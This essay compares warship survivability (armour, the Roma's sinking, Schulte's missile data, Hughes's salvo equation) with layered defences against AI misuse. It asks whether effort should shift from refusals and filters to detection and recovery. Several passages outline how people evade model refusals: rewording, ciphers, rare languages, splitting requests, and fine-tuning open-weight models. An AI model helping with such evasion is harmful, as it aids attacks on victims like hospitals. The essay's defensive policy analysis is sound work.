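# Naval armour, damage control and AI misuse: should AI safety shift from hardening model outputs to detection and recovery?

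## How ships and AI systems are protected

Naval survivability is the study of how warships can keep operating under attack. AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into a company's computers. In both fields, defenders have to choose between making one barrier strong enough to stop an attack and dividing their effort among several barriers, damage limitation and repair. Battleship builders relied mainly on a single barrier. Loke (2012), in *Naval Survivability and Susceptibility Reduction Study*, gives the example of Japan's Yamato class, whose sloping armour was rated to withstand an 18-inch shell at 23,000 yards when Allied battleships carried 16-inch guns. After the Second World War, navies stopped building such ships and relied instead on interception, decoys, duplicated equipment and damage control. The first defence against AI misuse is a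 model that refuses harmful requests. The question is whether further effort should go into strengthening those refusals or, as in navies, into detecting attacks, limiting the harm and recovering.

### One missile against one ship

Bartlet and Savage, in *Naval Autonomous Surface Vehicle Recoverability*, start from NATO's definition of survivability, roughly a weapon system's capability to continue its mission under threat of combat. They divide it into three parts. Susceptibility is how likely an enemy is to find, target and hit the ship. Vulnerability is how much damage a hit does. Recoverability is how fully and how quickly the crew can restore the ship's functions afterwards.

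An attack with an anti-ship missile runs through these in order. Loke breaks it into a chain of events: an enemy has to be searching the area, detect the ship, track and identify it, compute a firing solution and launch, and then the missile has to reach the ship and do enough damage to put it out of action. Each event has a probability that depends on the one before, and the product of them all is the chance of losing the ship. If any link breaks, the ship survives. Folding everything up to the impact into one number gives a short form:

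P(survival) = 1 − P(hit) × P(kill, given a hit)

Suppose a missile has a 40% chance of hitting a ship and a hit has a 50% chance of killing it. The ship then survives 80% of such attacks. Halving either probability, through better interception or a tougher ship, raises survival to 90%. But if the ship is already tough enough that only one hit in ten is fatal, it survives 96% of attacks, and halving the chance of a hit adds just two percentage points. The value of improving one layer depends on how good the other layers already are, as in any defence where an attack has to pass several stages.

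Work on the early links begins years before any launch, when builders shape the hull to scatter radar waves and shield the engine exhaust from heat-seeking sensors. A ship's own radar can also reveal it, because an enemy receiver can pick up the transmissions at about twice the distance at which the radar could detect that enemy.

Once a missile is in the air, the defenders can shoot it down (a hard kill) or defeat it by decoy, jamming or deception (a soft kill). Semaphore's *Warship Survivability*, a 2008 briefing from the Royal Australian Navy's Sea Power Centre, describes how these measures are layered. Surveillance aircraft give early warning, long-range missiles cover a wide area around the fleet, a decoy called Nulka draws the incoming missile away, and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, engages any missile that gets through. Phalanx is a point defence weapon, which a ship uses at short range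 to destroy a missile aimed at it. Other ships and aircraft can carry some of the outer layers.

If the missile gets through all of this, the damage depends largely on decisions the designers made long before. Watertight compartments confine flooding. Two sets of engines in separate compartments make it unlikely that one explosion will stop the ship, and some armour may still surround the ammunition magazines. Missiles tend to do localised damage, according to Semaphore, but a ship can be useless without sinking. Loke distinguishes a total kill, where the ship sinks or the crew abandons it, from a mission kill, where it floats but has lost something it needs to fight, such as its radar or its power plant.

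Damage control is the crew's work to contain fire and flooding and to restore systems after a hit. Fire is often the more urgent problem, because it can reach fuel or ammunition and burns through cables that feed undamaged equipment elsewhere. According to Bartlet and Savage, crews close doors and ventilation, cool the bulkheads around the burning compartment, plug leaks, shore up weakened structure, run portable pumps and reroute electrical supply. Loke describes recovery in two stages. While the fight continues, the crew gets backup systems running, perhaps at reduced performance. Proper repairs wait until the ship is out of danger. The first stage can be quick. In 1991 two mines exploded near the cruiser USS Princeton and almost broke it in two, but according to Semaphore, the crew had its air-defence system working again within 15 minutes and the ship stayed on duty for another 30 hours.

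Loke counts damage control as reducing vulnerability because it keeps a damaged ship from being lost, while Bartlet and Savage put it under recoverability. The second usage is more convenient here because it separates what designers build into the ship from what people do after a hit.

### One harmful request to a hosted model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines malicious use as intentionally using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm. Misuse has that meaning throughout, so it excludes accidental malfunctions and cases in which an AI system escapes human control without anyone intending it.

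How defenders can respond to misuse depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can therefore filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and cut users off. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

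A criminal who wants to hold a hospital's files for ransom might ask a hosted model to write an email that tricks staff into giving away their passwords and a program that encrypts the files.

Refusal training is the first defence against the request. During development, human raters score the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. In adversarial training, developers also construct attacks on their own model, known as jailbreaks, and train it to refuse them. This training changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model has the protection. The criminal can try to get around it by rewording the request, putting it in cipher or in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting the job into requests that each look innocent, such as one for a polite reminder about expiring passwords.

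Filters work separately from the model's own refusals. One can check the request before the model processes it, and another can check the answer before the user receives it. Filters need extra computing power, and determined attackers get past some of them. Refusal training and filters together make up output hardening, which is meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

Account monitoring covers multiple exchanges. The password reminder may pass every filter, but the same account might also have asked how to encrypt a large file system without setting off alarms, and how hospitals usually negotiate. Seeing these requests together, the provider can flag the account for review or close it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some forms of misuse are hard to detect this way, and that enforcement can affect people doing legitimate safety research.

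If the criminal still gets the email and the program, the provider has no defences left, but the hospital has its own. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, can make a stolen password useless. Regularly checking for software flaws and patching them closes other ways in. If the intruder gets inside, a network divided into segments keeps the infection from spreading everywhere, and backup equipment can keep the most important services running. Afterwards staff rebuild the machines from offline backups, without paying, and report the incident so that others can prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this side of the problem societal resilience, and sorts its measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help recovery from it or adapt society to the next one.

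The whole arrangement is an example of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection are arranged so that one can catch what another misses. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four such layers for AI: safeguards in training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment and the resilience of society. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one in a thousand, but only if they fail independently. If a single trick defeats all three, the figure goes back to one in ten, and an intelligent attacker will look for such a trick. The same update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several of them. The hospital's backups are valuable partly because a clever prompt has no effect on them.

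With an open-weight model the sequence is much shorter, and most of the remaining protection lies with the hospital. The criminal runs the model on a private computer, where no provider can filter the exchange or close an account. The model has still been trained to refuse, but a user with some skill can undo this by training it further, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

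### A provisional mapping

The two sequences are similar enough to compare. The pairings below are an inference from the two literatures and do not appear in any of the works cited. The cases that follow will test them.

| Defence against AI misuse | Naval counterpart | Reason for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Armour | The protection is built into the thing itself and works without outside help |
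| Input and output filters | Point defence | A separate system stops a particular attack at the last moment |
| Account monitoring | Sensors | Operators learn that an attack is under way and who is behind it |
| Patching of targets | Reduced vulnerability | An attack that arrives does less damage |
| Incident response | Damage control | People contain the harm and restore function |

At least one row is already awkward, since armour takes effect when a shell strikes and a refusal comes before anyone has suffered harm.

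No published work seems to compare the end of naval armour with defence against AI misuse. The closest naval precedent concerns ordinary computer security. *Cyber Resilience for Navy Tactical Platforms* (Hershey, Daniel and Miller, 2019) begins with the destroyer USS Abner Read, which lost its stern to a mine in August 1943 and was back in the war four months later. The paper proposes preparing a ship's computers for attack in the same way. Procedures for a cyberattack would appear in the same manuals as those for fire and flooding and follow the same steps: make the ship safe, warn those affected, isolate the damaged systems, stop the spread and prepare for recovery. This shows that damage control can extend from a ship's structure to its software, at least where a trained crew is in charge of the software. The paper does not address what the maker of a tool should do about people who misuse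 it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from advanced AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Patching the hospital's computers counts as adaptation, but making the model refuse does not, because a refusal limits who can use the capability.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

Hardly anyone proposes giving up prevention. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take the growing number of incidents as evidence that prevention alone is not enough. They make societal resilience a fourth research area, alongside risk assessment, development and control, and present it as a complement to prevention. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, likewise argues that preparing society must reinforce AI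 governance, not replace it.

*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) accepts that prevention and recovery complement each other, but notes that investment in one competes with investment in the other because computing power, time and human attention are finite. The question is therefore whether, given the refusals and filters that exist today, one more engineer or one more million dollars would reduce the expected harm from misuse more if put into output hardening or into detecting misuse, protecting targets and recovering.

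*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the balance is already wrong because discussion of AI safety has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). However, the paper is about AI systems escaping control, and its criticism seems too strong for misuse, since two large international assessments now each give resilience a chapter. Spending is a better indicator than chapters, but the available figures do not settle the matter either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known spending on resilience as small, with for example up to £4 million in seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute, against $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. This compares resilience with the whole industry. Only a comparison with spending on refusals and filters would show which of the two is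 short of money, and even then a budget might be small because the measures do little good. The same report found hardly any concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms involving AI.

The answer may also depend on the kind of harm. A hospital with good backups can recover its files after a ransomware attack, but deaths from an engineered disease can't be reversed.

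## The battleship Roma and the end of heavy armour

### What the armour was rated to stop

Armour was meant to make a hit survivable, and designers could calculate how well it would work against a particular shell. By the time of the First World War, plate that could stop the heaviest shells weighed too much to cover more than part of the hull. Medium plate could be worse than none, because it could trigger a shell's fuse without keeping the shell out.

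American designers acted on this with the Nevada class, begun in 1912. They put the thickest plate they could around the magazines, engines and control stations and left most of the rest bare, a scheme known as all-or-nothing armour. The protected part, or citadel, was roughly an armoured box with a lid and no floor. Armour-piercing shells that hit the bare parts would often pass straight through without exploding, and the citadel enclosed enough buoyant space to help keep the ship afloat if the ends flooded.

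How thick the sides and lid had to be depended on the range. A shell fired from nearby arrives fast and almost flat, and strikes the belt, the thick armour along the ship's side. A shell fired from further off has lost speed, so at some distance it can no longer pierce the belt. It also falls more steeply, and at a still greater distance it comes down through the deck. The immune zone is the band of ranges in between, where a given shell pierces neither:

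R(belt) < R < R(deck)

Here R is the attacker's range, R(belt) is the longest range at which the shell pierces the belt, and R(deck) is the shortest range at which it pierces the deck.

The American South Dakota class of 1942 had a sloping belt about 12 inches thick and a main armoured deck of about 6 inches. Against a 2,240-pound shell from the US Navy's own 16-inch gun, its published immune zone ran from about 17,700 to 30,900 yards. When the navy introduced a 2,700-pound shell for the same gun, the zone shrank to between about 20,500 and 26,400 yards, less than half as wide, although the ship's armour had not changed. A model's refusal rate in a jailbreak test likewise applies to the attacks tested and may be a poor guide to how the model will respond to new ones.

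Even armour that worked did not always keep a ship in battle. In a night action off Guadalcanal in November 1942, 27 shells hit USS South Dakota. Most went through the unarmoured superstructure without exploding, and the two that struck armour shattered. But the damage knocked out the ship's radars and worsened an electrical failure that had already begun, and the captain had to withdraw.

### Two guided bombs

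Italy's armistice with the Allies became public on 8 September 1943. Early the next morning Admiral Carlo Bergamini led the main Italian battle fleet out of La Spezia, with the new battleship Roma as his flagship. German Dornier 217 bombers found the fleet that afternoon north of Sardinia. Bergamini seems to have taken them for an Allied escort, and his gunners held their fire until the attack began.

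The bombers carried the Fritz X, an armour-piercing bomb of about one and a half tonnes with movable control surfaces in its tail. The bomb aimer watched a flare on the tail and steered the bomb by radio with a small joystick. The first bomb to hit Roma struck the starboard side near the middle of the ship, went through the hull and exploded underneath. Water flooded the after engine room and two boiler rooms, electrical fires broke out, and the ship lost speed. Minutes later a second bomb hit further forward and probably exploded in the forward engine room. The magazines of the second main turret then blew up, throwing the turret overboard. Roma capsized and broke in two within about half an hour of the first hit. Counts of the dead, who included Bergamini, range from 1,253 to 1,393.

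Roma's armoured deck was about as thick as South Dakota's, which was respectable protection against shells. Against unguided bombs, ships were also protected by the difficulty of hitting them from high up. A bomb needs speed to pierce a thick deck, and an unpowered bomb gets most of its speed from height. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 6,000 metres hits at √(2gh), or about 340 metres per second. But it takes at least 35 seconds to fall, and in that time a ship at 25 knots moves about 450 metres, nearly twice Roma's length. Bomber crews could therefore drop from high up and usually miss a manoeuvring ship, or drop from low down and fail to pierce the deck. A bomb that could be steered as it fell could be dropped from high up and still hit. The immune zone didn't protect against this, because it was defined for shells fired from other ships, and a bomb falling almost vertically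 behaved like a shell fired from far beyond the zone's outer edge.

Some ships survived hits from the Fritz X. Roma's sister ship Italia was hit the same afternoon and reached Malta. A week later, off Salerno, another bomb went through the British battleship Warspite to a boiler room and blew out part of the bottom, but the crew kept the ship afloat. Roma sank because its magazines exploded. No navy could have thickened its decks in time to counter the new weapon, and the Allies instead attacked its radio link. By early 1944 their escort ships carried transmitters to jam it, an early form of soft kill.

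### Why navies gave armour up

The dates do not support the usual story that anti-ship missiles ended heavy armour, or the impression Roma can give that guided weapons did. The United States cancelled its last battleship design, the Montana class, in July 1943, some weeks before Roma sank. No navy finished a battleship begun after the war, yet a ship-launched missile did not sink a warship until 1967.

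Aircraft were the main reason battleships became obsolete. Carrier planes could strike from about 200 miles, roughly ten times the range of a battleship's guns, so a ship built for gun duels might never get to fight one. Bombs also kept getting heavier, and in November 1944 British bombers sank the German battleship Tirpitz with five-tonne Tallboys, which no practical deck armour could have stopped.

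Torpedoes were a separate problem because they could hit the hull below the armour belt. Designers protected against them mainly with layers of bulkheads and with empty or liquid-filled spaces that absorbed the explosion. Ships built this way could hold out for a long time. American aircraft needed about 19 torpedoes and 17 bombs to sink Musashi, one of the two Yamato-class battleships. But the attackers could keep coming back, and the planes they lost cost far less than a battleship.

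All this explains why navies stopped building battleships, but not why they also gave up protecting smaller warships. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the case for armour "ended with the atomic bomb". Naval planners came to expect that every hit would sink a ship, so ships would have to survive by other means.

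The expectation was too simple, since the old battleship Nevada stayed afloat through two atomic explosions in the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, though it was too radioactive to return to service. But as an account of what planners believed, Hughes's explanation fits the dates better than the missile does, because missiles arrived when most of the armour had already gone. Aircraft probably ended the armoured gun ship, and the atomic bomb then removed the reason to make its successors tough.

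Hughes thinks the navies overcorrected. Interest in staying power, a ship's ability to absorb hits and keep fighting, did not revive as the threat of nuclear war receded. He connects this with instability in modern naval combat, in which the side with greater combat potential can more easily lose because ships have great firepower and little toughness. Staying power is also the design feature that depends least on how a battle goes, and it still helps a crew whose commander has made a mistake. Refusal training has some of the same merit, because it works when nobody is watching the account. Hughes's history is a warning against dropping a protection that still stops ordinary attacks just because a future attack might defeat it.

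Weight would have limited armour in any case. Hughes quotes the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who wrote in 1911 that a ship of a given tonnage could not have the greatest speed, the heaviest guns, the thickest armour and the longest endurance all at once. A square foot of steel one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds, so a six-inch armoured deck 250 feet long and 60 feet wide, covering only the middle of a modern American Arleigh Burke destroyer, would weigh roughly 1,600 tons. That is a sixth of the ship's 9,700 tons, before adding any side armour, and much of it would sit high up, where it reduces stability. The ship would have to give up weapons or fuel, or grow larger and cost more.

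Radar made armour less useful as well. A radar antenna has to be mounted high to detect distant targets, and it can't be enclosed in armour because steel plate blocks radio waves. South Dakota's withdrawal in 1942 had already shown how much a ship could lose with its citadel intact. Ships have since come to depend far more on their sensors, above all for shooting down missiles. Hughes also estimates that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ammunition as a mission kill, which puts it out of action without sinking it.

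### What plate can still do

Thick armour could plausibly defeat many of today's missiles. The early Exocet, a French anti-ship missile, has a warhead of about 165 kilograms and flies at roughly 300 metres per second, so the warhead has about 7 megajoules of kinetic energy. The 2,240-pound shell in the South Dakota calculation still carried about 100 megajoules at 20,000 yards, and the belt was meant to stop it. Missile makers have mostly designed their warheads for thin hulls, so a battleship's belt would probably keep such a warhead out. If an enemy needed bigger missiles to penetrate the armour, it could carry fewer of them, so the armour would help even if some got through.

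But attackers can adapt more cheaply than shipbuilders can. A missile can climb at the end of its flight and dive onto the deck, or carry a shaped charge, which focuses the explosion into a jet that cuts through thick metal. It can also wreck the radars without touching the belt, and a torpedo exploding under the keel avoids the armour altogether. The first argument is right about what would happen if an Exocet hit the belt, but it does not show that 1,600 tons of steel would protect a destroyer better than the same weight of interceptors, decoys, pumps and duplicate machinery.

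Fairly light armour can still stop many fragments. Modern warships commonly have local armour around magazines, command spaces and important machinery, made of steel plate or Kevlar, the fibre in bulletproof vests. This is the all-or-nothing idea on a much smaller scale. It limits how far damage spreads but isn't expected to make the ship immune.

### The battleship proposed in 2025

On 22 December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of American battleships, beginning with USS Defiant. In *President Trump Announces New Battleship* (2025), the U.S. Navy promised "the most lethal surface combatant ever constructed". If heavy armour were coming back, we would expect to see it on these ships.

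The published plans give little sign of heavy armour. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Guided Missile Battleship (BBG[X]) Program* (2026) puts the ship at 840 to 880 feet long, with a displacement of more than 35,000 tons. The heavily armoured Iowa class of the Second World War was 887 feet long and displaced about 57,000 tons, so the new ship would be nearly as long but perhaps 20,000 tons lighter. Naval News' *U.S Navy's Top Brass Unveils Additional BBG(X) Battleship Information* lists 128 vertical missile launch cells, 12 hypersonic missiles, a railgun (which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force) and two lasers, but no armour belt. In CSIS's *The Golden Fleet's Battleship Will Never Sail*, Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Washington think tank, writes that the ship will have neither the big guns nor the heavy armour of earlier battleships.

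The ship might still be tougher than a destroyer. In January the Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates costs for Congress, noted that the price could rise if the ship has more compartments or internal structure than current ships. The Navy has not published a detailed protection scheme, but these features would follow the post-war approach of containing damage inside the hull.

Navy officials justify the ship by the missiles and command staff it could carry. According to Naval News, Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, told a conference in January that "Battleships are obsolete" but that the Navy needs this ship. The destroyer of about 13,500 tons that the Navy had been planning could carry the hypersonic missiles only without its gun or with half as many missile cells. The larger ship would also have room for a command staff, replacing space the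 Navy is losing as its old cruisers retire.

Opponents mainly object to putting so much into one ship. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the ship suits the Navy's concept of distributed operations, which spreads sensors and weapons over many ships and aircraft. CSIS expects the result to be a small number of large, expensive and potentially vulnerable ships.

The costs strengthen the objection. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (August 2026) puts the first ship at about $23 billion and all 15 at about $275 billion, an average of just over $18 billion each. The Navy's figures are lower, at $15 billion for the first ship and $10 billion for each of the next two, according to CRFB's *CBO Estimates Trump Class Battleships to Cost $275 Billion Over 30 Years*. The design is not settled, and the budget office calls its estimates "highly uncertain",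 according to Breaking Defense's *First Trump-class battleship could cost more than $23B* (2026). If the ship grew to 41,000 tons, the first one would cost 16% more.

An Arleigh Burke destroyer costs about $2.7 billion, so the average battleship would cost more than six of them. Six destroyers would have 576 launch cells (96 each) to the battleship's 128, and an enemy would have to find and hit six ships. The destroyers could not carry the hypersonic missiles or the railgun, so Trinque's argument still holds against this comparison if those weapons are worth the difference, and neither side is arguing about thick armour.

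The programme was in political trouble before the November 2026 elections. In July the White House asked for about $1 billion in a stopgap spending bill to start buying parts, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan headwinds buffet $1B 'anomaly' for Trump battleship* (2026) reported resistance in both parties. In August Smith and Courtney, the senior Democrats on the House committee and subcommittee that oversee the Navy, called the ship an "ill-conceived vanity project". The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

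The outgoing Republican Senate also gave the battleship little support. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the November spending bill, highlights $1.9 billion for an additional destroyer and does not mention the battleship, though it may omit some funding for the ship. The naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026), in *So, the Defense Appropriations Bill Just Dropped*, read the bill itself as leaving "a dead program walking". Walsh (2026), in *Some of Trump's defense priorities are likely to die*, reports opposition in both the current Congress and the one that takes over in January.

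## What missile attacks on ships since 1967 show

### From the Eilat to the battles of 1973

The Israeli destroyer Eilat was the first warship lost to a ship-launched missile. On 21 October 1967 it was patrolling off Port Said when Egyptian missile boats, a fraction of its size, fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles. Each weighed more than two tonnes and found its target by radar. Three hit, and the ship sank with 47 dead. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) reports that Israeli intelligence knew about the missiles in Port Said but had not warned the captain. The Eilat had guns that might have hit a missile, but the attack surprised the crew and they did not use them.

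In December 1971 Indian missile boats surprised the Pakistani navy at Karachi. Six of their seven Styx missiles hit a target. The attack sank a destroyer and a minesweeper and wrecked the bridge of a second destroyer.

By October 1973, when Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel, the Israeli navy had spent six years preparing for the Styx. It had moved to small, fast missile boats with jammers and launchers for chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that reflects radar and gives a missile a false target. Its own missile, the Gabriel, had a range of about 12 nautical miles, compared with 25 for the Styx, so Israeli crews had to cross about 13 nautical miles of water where only the enemy could fire.

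On 8 October, four Egyptian boats off Baltim, on the Egyptian coast, fired 16 Styx missiles from nearly full range and ran for harbour. All 16 missed. The Israelis gave chase, fired 12 Gabriel missiles once they were close enough and sank three of the four boats. Over the war, Israel's enemies fired 47 Styx at its vessels and none hit, while 19 of the 50 Gabriels Israel fired hit enemy warships.

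The Styx, the missile that sank the Eilat, had become almost harmless to the Israeli navy. This was partly because Soviet designers meant it for large ships, and patrol boats are small and nimble, but probably mainly because of jamming and chaff. Gunners shot down incoming missiles on three occasions, but many of the officers involved thought those missiles would have missed anyway.

### Counting hits and misses

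Schulte was a US Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Hughes supervised his thesis. He tried to find every anti-ship cruise missile fired in combat since 1967 and sorted the target ships into three groups. Some ships, mostly merchant vessels, had no defences. Others had defences that their crews did not use because of surprise, inattention or a fault. The crews of the rest fought back with guns, missiles, decoys or jamming.

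| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Share that hit | Share that hit from May 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenceless | 63 | 57.5 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| Had defences but did not use them | 38 | 26 | 0.684 | 0.630 |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 0.264 | 0.450 |

The half hit is a near miss that sank a wooden fishing boat. Some missiles miss even when the target does nothing to defend itself. Allowing for those misses, Schulte's figures imply that defended ships stopped about two-thirds of the missiles that would otherwise have hit them.

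Nobody assigned these ships to their groups at random, and a few episodes dominate the totals. The 47 Styx missiles of 1973 make up more than a third of those fired at defended ships. Without them, the hit rate is 32 in 74, or 43%. The rise to 45% after 1982, which Schulte read as a trend in the missile's favour, rests on only nine hits from 20 missiles. Five of those hits were on one Iranian patrol boat, the Joshan, which American warships attacked in 1988. Without those five, the rate is four hits from 15 missiles, or 27%, almost the same as the overall rate. It seems safe to conclude that using the defences helps a great deal, but not to put a figure on a defended ship's chance of escaping.

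Schulte was most impressed by soft kill, the use of decoys or jamming. He found that in every engagement where an alert crew used it, the whole salvo missed its target. He could confirm only one hard kill, in February 1991, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile heading for USS Missouri. He thought that this attack could easily have ended in a hit. The Missouri was one of the last battleships with a heavy armour belt, but it still needed another ship to protect it from missiles.

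However, a decoyed missile keeps flying and can hit another ship. During the Falklands War of 1982, the frigate HMS Ambuscade used chaff to divert two Exocets. They then hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying helicopters, and started fires that led to its loss. Twelve men died. Similarly, when one AI provider refuses a harmful request, the user can take it to another.

Most of the ships that missiles hit were easy to disable. On average, 1.2 hits put a ship out of action and 1.8 sank it. But 21 of the 30 damaged or sunk vessels in the data displaced less than 1,000 tons. Schulte warned that his analysis was unreliable for warships above 7,000 tons, so it can't be applied to an Arleigh Burke destroyer.

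Even among smaller ships, toughness increased much less than size. Schulte's fitted curve gives about 0.7 Exocet hits to disable a 400-ton vessel and 1.6 to disable a 4,000-ton one, so a ship ten times as heavy takes a little over twice as many hits to disable. The curve explains less than half of the variation, partly because it doesn't account for where a missile struck or how well the crew fought the damage.

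### The salvo equation

Older models of sea battles treated gunfire as steady, with two fleets gradually wearing each other down. Missiles arrive in bursts, called salvos, and Hughes wanted an equation for the effect of a single salvo.

Suppose force A attacks force B, and let A and B also stand for the number of ships on each side. Each attacking ship fires α missiles that are accurate enough to hit if nobody stops them, so the whole force sends αA. Each defending ship can destroy b₃ of them, which removes b₃B. The rest hit. If it takes b₁ hits to put a defending ship out of action, which is its staying power, the number of ships that B loses is:

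ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

The answer cannot be less than zero or more than B. Swapping the two sides gives A's losses when B fires back.

As an illustration, take two defending ships that can each stop three missiles when their crews are ready.

| Attack | Missiles that hit | Ships disabled if one hit is enough | Ships disabled if it takes two hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six missiles, crews ready | 0 | 0 | 0 |
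| Eight missiles, crews ready | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Three missiles, crews surprised | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Together, the two ships can stop exactly six missiles, so an attack with six achieves nothing. If one hit disables a ship, two more missiles are enough to disable both. A commander who slightly underestimates the attack can therefore lose both ships.

Against eight missiles, enabling each ship to stop one more would save both ships, while doubling their staying power would save only one. If the two improvements cost the same, better interception is the better purchase. It doesn't help in the surprise attack, however, because the crews never use it. Ships with doubled staying power would still have half a ship's worth of fighting power between them, which in practice means one ship out of action and the other damaged.

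The subtraction does not describe software filters very well. A filter can check the thousandth request as carefully as the first, so the number of harmful answers that get through depends more on the filter's error rate than on a fixed capacity. The people who review suspicious accounts are easier to overwhelm. A new jailbreak resembles the surprise attack because it can make a filter nearly useless until someone notices, and the harm then depends on how well prepared the targets are.

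Hughes also used the equation to compare a few strong ships with many weaker ones. What matters to each side is the fraction of its force that it loses, and for B this is:

ΔB / B = (αA − b₃B) / (b₁B)

If A has twice as many ships as B, each of B's ships faces twice as many missiles as it would in an equal fight, and B must spread its own missiles over twice as many targets. For the two sides to lose equal fractions of their ships, each of B's ships must be twice as strong as each of A's in attack, in defence and in the number of hits it can take. Hughes found that having more ships was the only advantage that helped consistently. This supports the objection to buying one battleship for the price of six destroyers, especially if doubling a ship's size does not double the number of hits it can take.

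### Why staying power still matters

A ship in battle seldom performs as well as its designers intended. In a fuller version of the model, Hughes multiplies defensive power by two numbers between zero and one, one for the crew's alertness and one for its training. He similarly reduces striking power for poor training and for failure to find the enemy. He does not reduce staying power, because the compartments and bulkheads are there even if the crew did not notice the attack.

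In the example above, suppose the crews are half as alert as they should be. Each ship then stops 1.5 missiles instead of three. The six missiles that previously did no damage now score three hits, which put both ships out of action if one hit is enough to disable a ship. If each ship has a staying power of two hits, the loss is 1.5 ships.

This reasoning underlies Hughes's view that staying power depends least on how a battle goes, which he repeated in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). The equation probably understates the value of staying power, because a hull that can survive a missile also has a better chance of surviving a mine or a torpedo, while interceptors do not help against mines.

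Staying power might not be very expensive. Schulte cites a 1990 study at a US Navy research centre that produced a ship design with five times the staying power for a 25% higher price. For the same money, a navy could buy four such ships instead of five ordinary ones, and the fleet would have four times the total staying power. But these figures come from a design study and have not been tested in combat.

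When Hughes varied the inputs, none of the three qualities (striking power, defensive power and staying power) consistently came out ahead. The best choice changed with the characteristics of both fleets. He could therefore argue that staying power was neglected and dependable, but not that it was always the best investment.

He also admitted that the equation leaves out a good deal. It assumes that missiles are spread evenly over the targets and that none get through until the defence reaches its limit, though in a real attack some would get through earlier. It also counts only damage, so it misses an attack's other effects. At Jutland in 1916, a German torpedo attack hit no British battleship, but it made the British commander turn away, which let the German battleships escape.

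The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the inputs before a battle. One of Hughes's students, Thomas Beall, tested simple combat equations on 14 battles from the two world wars and found that they reproduced the results fairly well, but he had to supply the actual hit rates and the times when each ship opened fire. Hughes thought that even a very detailed simulation could not predict a battle without such information. He meant the salvo equation to help find which features matter before engineers work on the details. The same caution applies to any similar model of AI misuse, since the chance that a future jailbreak gets past a filter is also unknown.

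### The Moskva, the Red Sea and Iran

Missile attacks on ships became much rarer after Schulte's study. Wills (2022), a naval analyst at an American think tank, found only a handful between 1994 and 2022, and they fit Schulte's groups fairly well. In 2006 the Lebanese group Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Beirut. The ship had defences, but its crew did not expect a cruise missile, even though the Israeli navy had previously defeated Styx missiles. In 2016 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, hit the unarmed transport Swift in the Red Sea. Soon afterwards they attacked the American destroyers Mason and Nitze, whose crews successfully defended the ships.

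The largest warship in this group was the Russian cruiser Moskva, the flagship of the Black Sea Fleet, which displaced about 12,000 tons and carried long-range and short-range air-defence missiles and rapid-firing guns. In April 2022 Ukraine said it had hit the ship with two Neptune missiles. Russia blamed a fire that set off ammunition, and the ship sank under tow. Wills counts it among the ships that could have defended themselves but did not, though he notes that much about the incident remains unclear. Schulte's data could not show whether a ship of that size would be fragile. The loss of the Moskva suggests that size and heavy armament offer little protection if the crew does not use the weapons.

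From late 2023 the Houthis fired missiles and drones at merchant ships in the Red Sea and at the warships protecting them. A Center for Maritime Strategy analysis of the campaign up to March 2024 found no hit on a warship and put the hit rate for merchant ships at 2 to 5%. That estimate assumes only two hits, but by early March missiles had struck at least three merchant ships, the Marlin Luanda, the Rubymar and the True Confidence. Even several times as many hits would leave the rate far below Schulte's 91% for defenceless ships.

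Warships were shooting down many of the Houthi missiles for the merchant ships, which had not acquired defences of their own. Many of the missiles were also old or home-built. In July 2025 the Houthis sank two merchant ships that had no naval escort, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C, within a few days of each other.

The warships had some narrow escapes. In January 2024 a missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. If the missile was flying at the speed of an Exocet, it was roughly five seconds from impact. The Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt had to leave the operation because its combat systems did not work together properly. The Houthis never fired a salvo large enough to overwhelm a group of warships, so their failure does not show that modern defences could stop one. Wills has proposed testing this by loading a retired cruiser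 with defensive weapons, running them automatically and firing salvos of real missiles at it.

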